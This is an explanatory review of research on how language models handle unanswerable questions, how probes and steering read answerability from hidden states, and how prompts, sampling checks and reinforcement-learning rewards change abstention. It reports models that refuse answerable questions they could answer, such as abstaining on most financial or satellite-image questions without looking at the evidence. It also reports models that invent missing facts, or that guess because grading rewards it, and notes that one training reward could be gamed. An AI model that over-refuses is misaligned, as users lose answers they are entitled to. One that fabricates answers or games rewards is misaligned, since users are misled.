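# Internal signals of unanswerable questions in language models and their use for abstention

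## What makes a question unanswerable, and how can a signal of it be read from a model?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are sometimes asked questions that have no proper answer. A passage may lack the fact asked for, a maths problem may omit a number, or nobody may know the answer. The model should respond to such an unanswerable question with abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. It can say "I don't know", name the flaw in the question or ask for more information. Models often answer anyway. Researchers have found that a model's internal activity frequently differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, even when the model answers the unanswerable ones. They want to know what this difference consists of, why it so often fails to produce abstention, and whether a system could use it to trigger abstention.

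Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on maths problems altered to have no solution. In a typical failure, the problem asked how much a buyer would save by ordering an appliance through a television advertisement. The model's working listed three payments of $29.98 and a shipping and handling charge of $9.99, which the problem doesn't mention, and ended with the answer 6. The model did this despite instructions to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was lacking. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats such errors as answers to a different question from the one the user asked, in this case a problem that does state the charge.

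### The grounds of unanswerability

A question's ground of unanswerability is the reason it has no proper answer. Seven grounds recur in the research, and they call for different responses.

- The supplied passage lacks the answer. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, pair a text on Norman architecture, which came before Early Gothic, with the question of what came after Early Gothic. The model should report that the passage does not say.
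- A quantity is missing. In an example from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her. The dose depends on the dog's weight, so the model should ask for it.
- The wording is ambiguous. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" has one answer once the user adds "2006", as Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, point out. Without the year, the model can ask which film the user means or date each of them.
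- The question is structurally impossible, because a formal rule excludes every answer. Division by zero is the familiar case. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, add cot(−540°), which is undefined, and a line of Python that applies a text operation to a number. The model should say that no answer exists and name the rule.
- The question rests on a false premise, such as "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" The guidelines in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) accept the reply that leopards have no wings.
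- Nobody knows, or people do not agree. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, cite "Did we invent math or discover it?" as one of these known unknowns. A good reply says that the matter is open and may set out the main positions.
- The answer exists, but the model never learned it: the result of a match played after its training data ended, for instance. Here the model should admit the gap or look the answer up.

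Only the last ground depends on the model. No model can divide by zero or find the dog's weight in a question that omits it, but a model whose data end in July may easily give the match result that one whose data end in May cannot know. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore identifies such questions by testing a model instead of labelling them in advance. Each question that has an answer but that the model fails to solve is treated as a limit of that model, so the category includes failures of reasoning as well as gaps in knowledge. The paper also objects to a generic "I don't know", because the missing dog's weight calls for a clarifying question, not a web search, while the match result calls for a web search, not a clarifying question.

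When the task is to answer from a passage, a question is unanswerable if the passage doesn't contain the answer, even if the model remembers it from training. One of the datasets that Lavi and colleagues use consists of documents that appear nowhere on the web, so that the model cannot answer from memory.

Questions with a missing quantity or ambiguous wording are underspecified and become answerable once someone supplies the detail, whereas a known unknown stays unanswerable however much the user adds. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define the missing-quantity case exactly. They start with a problem whose premises logically entail exactly one answer. A premise is essential if the remaining premises no longer do so without it, and removing an essential premise produces a missing-premise problem. Their simplest example, "What is the value of a?",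 has no premises. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 worked on it for several minutes and answered 2.

The grounds for unanswerability overlap, and datasets mix them. SUM, the maths dataset from which Liu and colleagues drew their problems, contains problems with deleted information, ambiguous information, unrealistic conditions, unrelated objects or no question at the end. Kamiński and colleagues classify all of them as missing information. Itai and colleagues represent the limits of a model's knowledge with questions about invented novels, such as who wrote "Starlight Reverie". No model could have learned the answers, since the novels don't exist, so these questions are arguably closer to false premises. Papers also define terms differently. Du and Hu use "epistemic" unanswerability to mean that a passage lacks the answer, while Kamiński and colleagues use it to mean a known unknown.

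Whether a question is answerable also depends on what counts as given. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added unsupported statements to word problems. When a question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the problem contained no financial information and that it could not determine the total. When the same question began with the premise that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. The original problem supports neither statement. But a user may be entitled to stipulate a price, and Madiraju accepts that $42 is then a legitimate conditional answer. The appliance case is a clearer error because the model supplied the charge itself.

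Wen and colleagues' survey of abstention also covers safety refusal, or declining a request because it is harmful. This is separate from unanswerability, since a harmful question may be answerable.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describe each layer as an addition:

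new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then does further calculation on the token's own numbers. A token's list of numbers after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Qwen3-4B, the small model that Itai and colleagues study, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per hidden state, so a question of 20 tokens produces 720 hidden states.

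Researchers have to choose which tokens' hidden states to read. Kamiński and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, and Lavi and colleagues use the formatting tokens that follow the user's question. By then, attention can have carried over information from the whole question, and the model has not started its answer. Liu and colleagues instead sample hidden states from the model's written reasoning and average their readings over all the tokens so far.

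### Probes and directions

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant. The sigmoid turns a total of 0 into 0.5, a large positive total into nearly 1 and a large negative total into nearly 0. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for questions labelled unanswerable and low for the others, without changing the language model. Liu and colleagues trained one such probe per layer on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, and counted a problem as unanswerable when p exceeded 0.5.

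A second method needs no training. It averages the hidden states of many unanswerable questions, averages those of many answerable ones, and subtracts:

v = mean(h for unanswerable) − mean(h for answerable)

The resulting vector v, called the difference-in-means direction, points from the average answerable question to the average unanswerable one. To score a new question, we multiply each number in its hidden state by the matching number in v and add up the products. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for unanswerable questions and (1, 1) for answerable ones. Then v is (2, 0), so only the first number affects the score. A question at (2.5, 4) scores 5, and one at (1.2, 4) scores 2.4.

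The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of questions. If the unanswerable ones are also longer or come from a different source, v will partly encode length or source. Itai and colleagues therefore built pairs from a shared template, like the two versions of the Casino Royale question. Directions from these pairs changed the model's abstention more than directions from separately collected questions did.

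Both methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version, that this is true of some concepts, and substantial evidence against the claim that it is true of all. Researchers can also look for such directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many rarely active components.

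### Scoring a signal

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random unanswerable question scores above a random answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three unanswerable questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three answerable ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine pairs of one unanswerable and one answerable question, only 0.4 against 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

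To act on the score, a system also needs a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags the questions scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, which include two of the three unanswerable questions and one answerable one. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable, here 2/3. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the system flags, also 2/3. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

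Adding 0.5 to every score does not change the order or the AUROC, but all six questions now score above 0.5, so the system abstains on all of them.

| Measure at threshold 0.5 | Original scores | All scores raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (needs no threshold) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Answerable questions wrongly flagged | 0.33 | 1.00 |

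F1 stays the same because the gain in recall offsets the loss in precision. The change does appear in the last row, which Itai and colleagues report as the over-abstention rate. This rate includes every answerable question on which the model abstains, whether or not it would have answered correctly. Lavi and colleagues average the F1 scores of the two classes, and in this example that average drops from 0.67 to 0.33. The shift is realistic. When Lavi and colleagues applied a direction from one dataset to another, it still separated the two classes, but the best threshold had moved.

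Precision also depends on the mix of questions. Lavi and colleagues and Kamiński and colleagues test on sets that are half unanswerable. The same detector catches two thirds of unanswerable questions and wrongly flags one third of answerable ones. On a set of 300 questions with only 30 unanswerable, it would correctly flag 20 and wrongly flag 90, and its precision would fall to 0.18. Ren and colleagues divide their counts by the size of each class, which makes results comparable across sets with different mixes but does not measure how many flags will be false alarms.

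### Controls for what a probe reads

If unanswerable questions in a dataset tend to contain words like "future" or "meaning", the hidden states will reflect those words, and a probe can score well by detecting them rather than unanswerability. The standard check is to compare the probe with a classifier that has access only to the words, such as one based on TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). TF-IDF represents a text by how often each word occurs in it, with more weight on words that are rare in other texts. It ignores word order and doesn't use the language model.

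Kamiński and colleagues ran this control on the same data as their probes. On SelfAware, a set of known unknowns, TF-IDF alone reached an AUROC of 0.94. The answerable questions came from trivia-style collections and the unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so the label can be predicted from genre. On a passage dataset in which each question appears twice, once with the paragraph needed to answer it and once with a similar paragraph instead, TF-IDF scored 0.48, no better than guessing. A high probe score is therefore much stronger evidence of an internal signal on the second dataset than on the first, although a good TF-IDF score does not prove that the probe relies on words alone.

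*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes another control, in which researchers assign labels at random and retrain the probe. A probe that still does well must be memorising its examples. Linear probes memorise less than more complex ones, which is one reason most work on answerability uses them.

### Decoding, using and knowing

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that answerability can be decoded from the hidden states. Belinkov's central objection is that the probe and the model are trained separately, so the probe's success does not show whether the model uses the same information. He cites experiments in which models were trained on data where a property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could sometimes still predict the property from these models. Kamiński and colleagues accordingly call their own results "decoding claims, not causal ones".

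To find out whether a signal affects behaviour, researchers change it. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

h + a·v

If v points towards unanswerable questions, a positive a should make the model abstain more and a negative a should make it abstain less. Du and Hu compare the effect with that of random directions, since any large enough push can disturb a model. They also screen out broken text, which could be miscounted as abstention. In one test, they steered Mistral-7B towards abstention on answerable passage questions, and this screening cut the apparent effect from 34 percentage points to 4.

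A steering effect that survives such checks is evidence of causal influence, but it does not show how the model normally reaches its decision. Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may act on several features at once or work through a route the model does not ordinarily use. The opposite test removes the direction from the hidden state. If behaviour stays the same, the information may still matter, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

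A readable signal does not by itself show that the model "knows" a question has no answer. Du and Hu use the phrase as shorthand for a signal that a simple linear probe can find before the model starts to write, and add that the model need not act on it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a philosophy paper, sets four conditions for an internal state to count even as a representation. The state must carry information about something, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. Someone who can use a street map only to mop up milk, for example, is not exploiting its information about the city. A probe provides evidence about the first condition, and interventions such as steering provide evidence about the others. Yetman leaves open whether a state that meets all four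 amounts to knowledge or belief, so an accurate probe is not enough to justify the word "knowingly" in Liu and colleagues' title.

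## How well do models abstain when nobody reads their hidden states?

A method that reads a model's hidden states is worth having only if it improves on how often the model already abstains, and on what a better prompt or further training would achieve.

### Abstention in mid-2025 models

In June 2025 Kirichenko and colleagues released AbstentionBench, a set of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and tested 20 models on it. Seventeen of the datasets come from earlier work. For the other three, the team took maths and science problems that describe a situation and then ask about it, and deleted the description. In one resulting question, the model is asked how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, but is not given the ladder's length or any other speed.

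The benchmark counts a reply as an abstention even if it only expresses real uncertainty or still answers part of the question. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each reply. On replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, this judge was right 88% of the time and identified 83% of the abstentions. It is also given the dataset's label for whether abstention is appropriate, which may bias its verdicts in the models' favour.

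The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Averaged over the datasets, the best model was Qwen2.5 32B with 0.71, followed by GPT-4o with 0.69. Models came close to perfect recall on one set of known unknowns and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions without the patient's details. They rarely abstained on answerable questions. The results by ground for Llama 3.1 8B, here tested as a model rather than used as the judge, show which questions cause trouble:

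| Ground | Recall, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| The answer has changed since training | 0.95 |
| The user's intent is unclear | 0.82 |
| Nobody knows the answer | 0.79 |
| The answer depends on personal viewpoint | 0.73 |
| The context lacks a needed detail | 0.69 |
| The question has a false premise | 0.53 |

The format of a question may affect abstention as much as the reason it is unanswerable. The same model's recall was 0.91 on school maths problems with their descriptions removed, but 0.70 on harder maths and 0.53 on graduate-level science altered in the same way. The last two sets are multiple-choice, as is MediQ, and a list of options may make the model more likely to pick one.

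Larger models did hardly any better. Llama 3.1 had an average recall of 0.66 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion.

Training models to reason at length made abstention worse. Recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for DeepSeek R1 Distill, a version of it fine-tuned for reasoning, and from 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.43 for its reasoning version, s1.1. The average loss of "24%" that Kirichenko and colleagues report is therefore 24 percentage points, or about a third of the original recall. Both reasoning versions got more of the answerable questions right. On the ladder question, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing, tried several lengths of its own and then chose 6√2 metres per second from the options.

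The size of the loss depends on the kind of training. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 both learned by imitating reasoning that other models had written. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tried problems and training strengthened whatever led to a correct final answer. That stage lowered average recall only from 0.53 to 0.51 in the small version and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the large one. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 0.66, about the same as models without reasoning training. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found an effect in the same direction when it compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions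 were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were, on the whole, better at abstaining.

### Abstention in current models

Later models were tested on different questions, so their scores cannot be compared directly with the AbstentionBench figures, but they show that some models now abstain very often. *EarthRecord* (2026) gives models tools for examining satellite images and asks about changes in land use. Some questions ask the model to recognise something in the images or to compute a result. Twelve others have too little evidence for an answer, and each model tried those three times.

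| Model | Abstentions in 36 runs with too little evidence | Abstention on recognition questions | Abstention on computable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol abstained almost only when they should have. Astra did as well on the unanswerable questions but also abstained on many recognition questions, usually after two or three tool calls and without viewing an image. It declined 25 of these recognition questions in all three attempts. Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time, so the evidence for those 12 was sufficient, though this does not prove that Astra could have used it.

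*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports a less favourable result for eight current models, which could pick an option or abstain on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Claude models between 36% and 49%. The researchers then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. Abstention should have risen sharply, but it rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant for only two models. Most of the variation thus came from how readily each model abstains in general, not from whether the question had an answer. The task is harder than the satellite one in one respect, because a model has to know the right answer to notice that it is absent.

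How often a model abstains also depends only partly on how much it knows. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asked models to describe people, places and other entities. Two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each answered accurately 38.8% of the time. Llama made something up in 30% of cases and abstained in the other 31%, while Gemma made something up in 59% and abstained in under 3%. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on about half of the questions, which the paper describes as too many to be useful.

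In mid-2025, the most common failure was answering unanswerable questions. By late 2026, some leading models avoid this on some tests, but several now withhold answers to answerable questions more often than AbstentionBench found.

### Why training produces answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace models' guessing to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so the model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues prove that even a model that imitates its text well must make errors on such facts. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

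Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but the usual grading doesn't reward this. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing gives a higher expected score even when p is tiny. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so their choices favor guessing.

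*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 sequel in *Nature*, illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. An accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

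In the same experiment, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining on 61.7% of the questions when the prompt told it that errors carried no penalty. Correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 55.9. This suggests that the model had withheld a correct answer in only about one in eleven of these abstentions.

The proof that guessing is optimal assumes that some reply to each question would earn the point. This is true of a question about someone's birthday but not of a maths problem with no solution, where a guess and an abstention both earn 0. Kalai and colleagues also exclude ambiguous questions from their definition of an error. Their argument explains why models guess at hard questions that have answers, but it extends to unanswerable questions only if we assume that the habit of guessing carries over to them.

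In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models by reinforcement learning on solvable competition maths problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and "I don't know" earned nothing. After training, the models rarely abstained on unanswerable problems. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at or near zero. Shi et al. call this loss the hallucination tax. Only the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box counted as abstention, so some of the drop may come from models that stopped following the format, although the prompt specified it.

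Shi and colleagues built SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) to measure the tax and then reduce it. Liu and colleagues later used the same dataset. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote solvable competition problems to make them unanswerable, and could skip any that did not suit such a change. Two of the researchers checked 300 problems rewritten by o3-mini and GPT-4o, and judged 87% of o3-mini's to be properly unanswerable, so about one in eight training problems may be mislabeled. People verified all 246 problems in the test set.

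### Prompts that ask for abstention

In their survey, Wen and colleagues group methods for improving abstention by whether they are applied during pretraining, during later training, or while the model is answering. The methods that require the fewest resources belong to the last group and only change the prompt. In 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues found that models abstained more when the prompt included a hint that the question might be unanswerable.

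Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a longer system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. In it, they told the model to reply "I don't know" when there is too little evidence, and to ask for clarification when a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. This increased recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. They still doubt that a prompt can make up for a model's inability to reason about uncertainty.

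A prompt that warns of flawed instructions can raise abstention much more in newer models. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), models that plan a robot's actions received contradictory, physically impossible or otherwise unsuitable instructions. GPT 5.4 Mini abstained on 12% of them without the warning and on 82% with it. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 went from 19% to 92%. These figures cover only flawed instructions, so a model that refused every instruction would score 100%.

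Models may also abstain on answerable questions when they know the answer. *FinCutBench* (2026) asked models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial events from January to September 2026, first with four options and then with "I don't know" as a fifth. GPT-6 Astra answered 53.8% correctly when it had to choose. With the extra option, it abstained on 96.4% of the questions and answered 98.4% of the rest correctly. A model that knew 38% of the answers and guessed at random on the rest would also have scored 53.8% without the extra option. By that rough estimate, Astra withheld nine out of ten answers that it knew. The estimate may be too high, since a model can also beat chance by ruling out an option or two. GPT-5.6 Terra abstained less often, on 64% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from 38% to 19% of the total.

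A more precise prompt states what an error costs. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction of t/(1 − t) for an error. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 60% the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. Some over-abstention is deliberate here, because six out of ten of the answers withheld at 60% would have been right.

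The *Nature* paper tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, they all scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Stated confidence and agreement among answers

A system can also ask the model how confident it is and withhold the answer if that confidence is below a threshold. This works well if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better calibrated when the prompt used the right format. Calibration can still be very poor on hard questions. Most models tested by mid-2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, had calibration errors above 70%, according to *Evaluating large language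 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Even perfect calibration does not remove over-abstention. If the threshold is 80%, the system withholds every answer given with 70% confidence, even though seven out of ten of those would have been right. Stated confidence also works better for some reasons to abstain than for others. For example, a model asked when *Casino Royale* came out may answer 2006 with high confidence, without accounting for the possibility that the user meant another film of the same name.

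Repeated sampling doesn't rely on the model's own estimate. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes the idea behind such methods, which is that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer often gives incompatible answers on different attempts because it has no stable answer.

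Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, turns this disagreement into a number. The system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in reply to the same question, and a second language model usually makes this judgement. The system then works out the probability of each group. In the simplest version this is the group's share of the samples, while the full version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in it. The entropy is

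H = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

where the sum runs over all groups. Suppose ten samples fall into groups of six, three and one. Then H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. The system abstains when H exceeds a chosen threshold.

Grouping answers by meaning prevents differences in wording from counting as uncertainty, but two kinds of mistake remain. "Name a city in France" has many correct answers, so its entropy is high and the system may abstain unnecessarily. A model can also make the same unwarranted assumption every time. If it always assumes the same shipping charge for the appliance in Liu and colleagues' problem, its answers agree, so the entropy is 0 and the system does not abstain.

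The *Nature* paper measured the downside of a simpler check of this kind on SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the paper's scores, which subtract wrong answers from correct ones.

| Model | Correct answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
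| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed between two and four wrong answers for every correct one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who wanted to rank high on an ordinary leaderboard would have left the check out.

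### Training models to abstain

Early work trained models on examples of abstention. R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang, Shizhe Diao and colleagues introduced in 2023, first asks the model the questions in a training set. It marks those the model answers correctly as certain and the rest as uncertain, then fine-tunes the model to express the matching degree of certainty. The labels thus reflect what this particular model knows, but with some noise, because lucky guesses are marked as certain and slips as uncertain. Fine-tuning on these slips trains the model to doubt answers it could have given, which is a source of over-abstention.

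Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. Shi and colleagues repeated their training with 10% of the solvable problems replaced by problems from SUM. A correct answer to a solvable problem still earned 1, "I don't know" now earned 1 on an unanswerable problem, and everything else earned 0. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the results were:

| Test set | Solvable problems only | With 10% SUM |
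|---|---|---|
| Abstention on unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Abstention on SUM test problems | 2% | 90% |
| Abstention on SelfAware (known unknowns) | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school maths) | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 (competition maths) | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy on AMC23 (40 competition problems) | 57% | 50% |

The smallest of the four models barely changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable and needed 30%. Larger shares lowered accuracy on solvable problems more. With half of the problems unanswerable, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on solvable maths fell from about 36% to 25%. A drop in accuracy measures over-abstention only indirectly, because it also includes problems that the model tried and got wrong.

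Because training contained only maths, Shi and colleagues take the SelfAware result as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they tested abstention there only on unanswerable questions, and all their answerable test sets are maths. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything except maths problems would have scored just as well. A fair test would include ordinary factual questions the model can answer.

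In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for their reasoning as well as their final reply. They first asked people to judge whether maths and common-sense questions had a definite answer. The 83 participants who remained after exclusions scored well above chance and spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Reasoning models abstained less accurately than the participants and tended to write more when a question was unanswerable, even though they usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, so most of what followed was unnecessary.

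The researchers therefore designed a reward that falls with the amount of reasoning after that point:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Another language model finds that sentence. Suppose a model first mentions missing information in sentence 5, writes 20 sentences in total and abstains correctly. Its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 15/20, or about 0.63. If it stops after sentence 6 instead, its reward is about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention, but the trained models mostly wrote less.

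Four reasoning models were trained with this reward on a mix of 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Three of the models have about 4 billion parameters and one has 8 billion. For comparison, the same models were trained with two simpler rewards, one for accuracy alone and one for accuracy with a penalty on length.

| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Average tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions |
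|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 1,261 |
| Accuracy only | −2 points | 1,170 |
| Accuracy with length penalty | −9 points | 243 |
| Efficient reasoning | −3 points | 591 |

The efficiency reward raised recall on unanswerable questions by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the paper's results section, or 14.7% according to its abstract. The other two rewards also produced significant gains. The accuracy reward has no term for efficiency, so much of the improvement probably comes from rewarding correct abstentions. The efficiency reward had a clearer effect on reasoning length, which fell by more than half on unanswerable questions, with much less loss of accuracy than under the plain length penalty.

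The test conditions were favourable in two respects. Training and test questions came from the same two collections, AbstentionBench and a set of school maths problems with one quantity removed. Every prompt also warned the model that information might be missing and told it to abstain if so, in both training and testing.

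## Do hidden states show that a question has no answer?

Researchers who work on detection look for a difference between answerable and unanswerable questions in a model's hidden states, rather than using prompts or training to change what it writes. Most of their evidence comes from questions about a supplied passage, because they can remove the needed fact and keep nearly everything else the same. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found such a difference in models that usually answered the unanswerable questions anyway. Lavi and colleagues later used this difference to build a detector and tested it on datasets other than the one they had built it from.

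### Passages without the answer

The two papers share three datasets. For SQuAD 2.0, annotators read a Wikipedia paragraph and wrote questions that seem to fit it but that it doesn't answer. Natural Questions (NQ) consists of queries that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia article. To make a query unanswerable, Slobodkin and colleagues took the paragraphs of the article that annotators had not marked as containing the answer, and gave the model the one closest in meaning to the query.

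Answering a MuSiQue question requires facts from several paragraphs. To name the county where the chess player Ye Rongguang was born, a reader needs one paragraph that gives his birthplace, Wenzhou, and another that links Wenzhou to a county. The unanswerable version replaces a needed paragraph with a similar one that lacks the fact.

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) measures several cues that such constructions can leave behind. Each cue's score is how often it ranks the answerable version of a pair above the unanswerable one, with 0.5 as chance. Counting how many of the question's words occur in the passage scores 0.993 on SQuAD paragraphs when the unanswerable questions are about something else. It scores only 0.573 on the questions that SQuAD's annotators wrote, so word matching helps little there.

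MuSiQue looks less reliable, because a classifier that sees the passages but not the question scores 0.759, perhaps because a swapped-in paragraph fits poorly with its neighbours. However, Chen and colleagues used the dataset's original pairs. On a rebuilt version like Slobodkin and colleagues', Kamiński and colleagues found that their word-frequency control did no better than chance.

### The first evidence

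Slobodkin and colleagues tested Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion). Their plain prompt only asked the model to answer from the passage. A second version added a hint to reply "unanswerable", or a similar phrase, if the model could not answer. They also trained a probe on hidden states from the plain prompt. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for spotting unanswerable questions with Flan-T5. The last row is calculated from the numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in the test sets.

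| | SQuAD 2.0 | NQ | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, plain prompt | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Model's replies, prompt with hint | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| Probe, plain prompt | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Calling every question unanswerable | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

The hint raised Flan-T5's F1 on NQ from 5.7 to 85.6. A system that abstained on every question would score almost as well, because 69% of the NQ test questions are unanswerable. But Flan-T5 still answered questions when given the hint, and gave the exact answer to 56.3% of the answerable ones, compared with 65.5% without the hint.

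Some other models respond much less to such an instruction. Chen and colleagues told twelve models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of those questions, and most also refused more than a tenth of the questions whose answers were in the documents.

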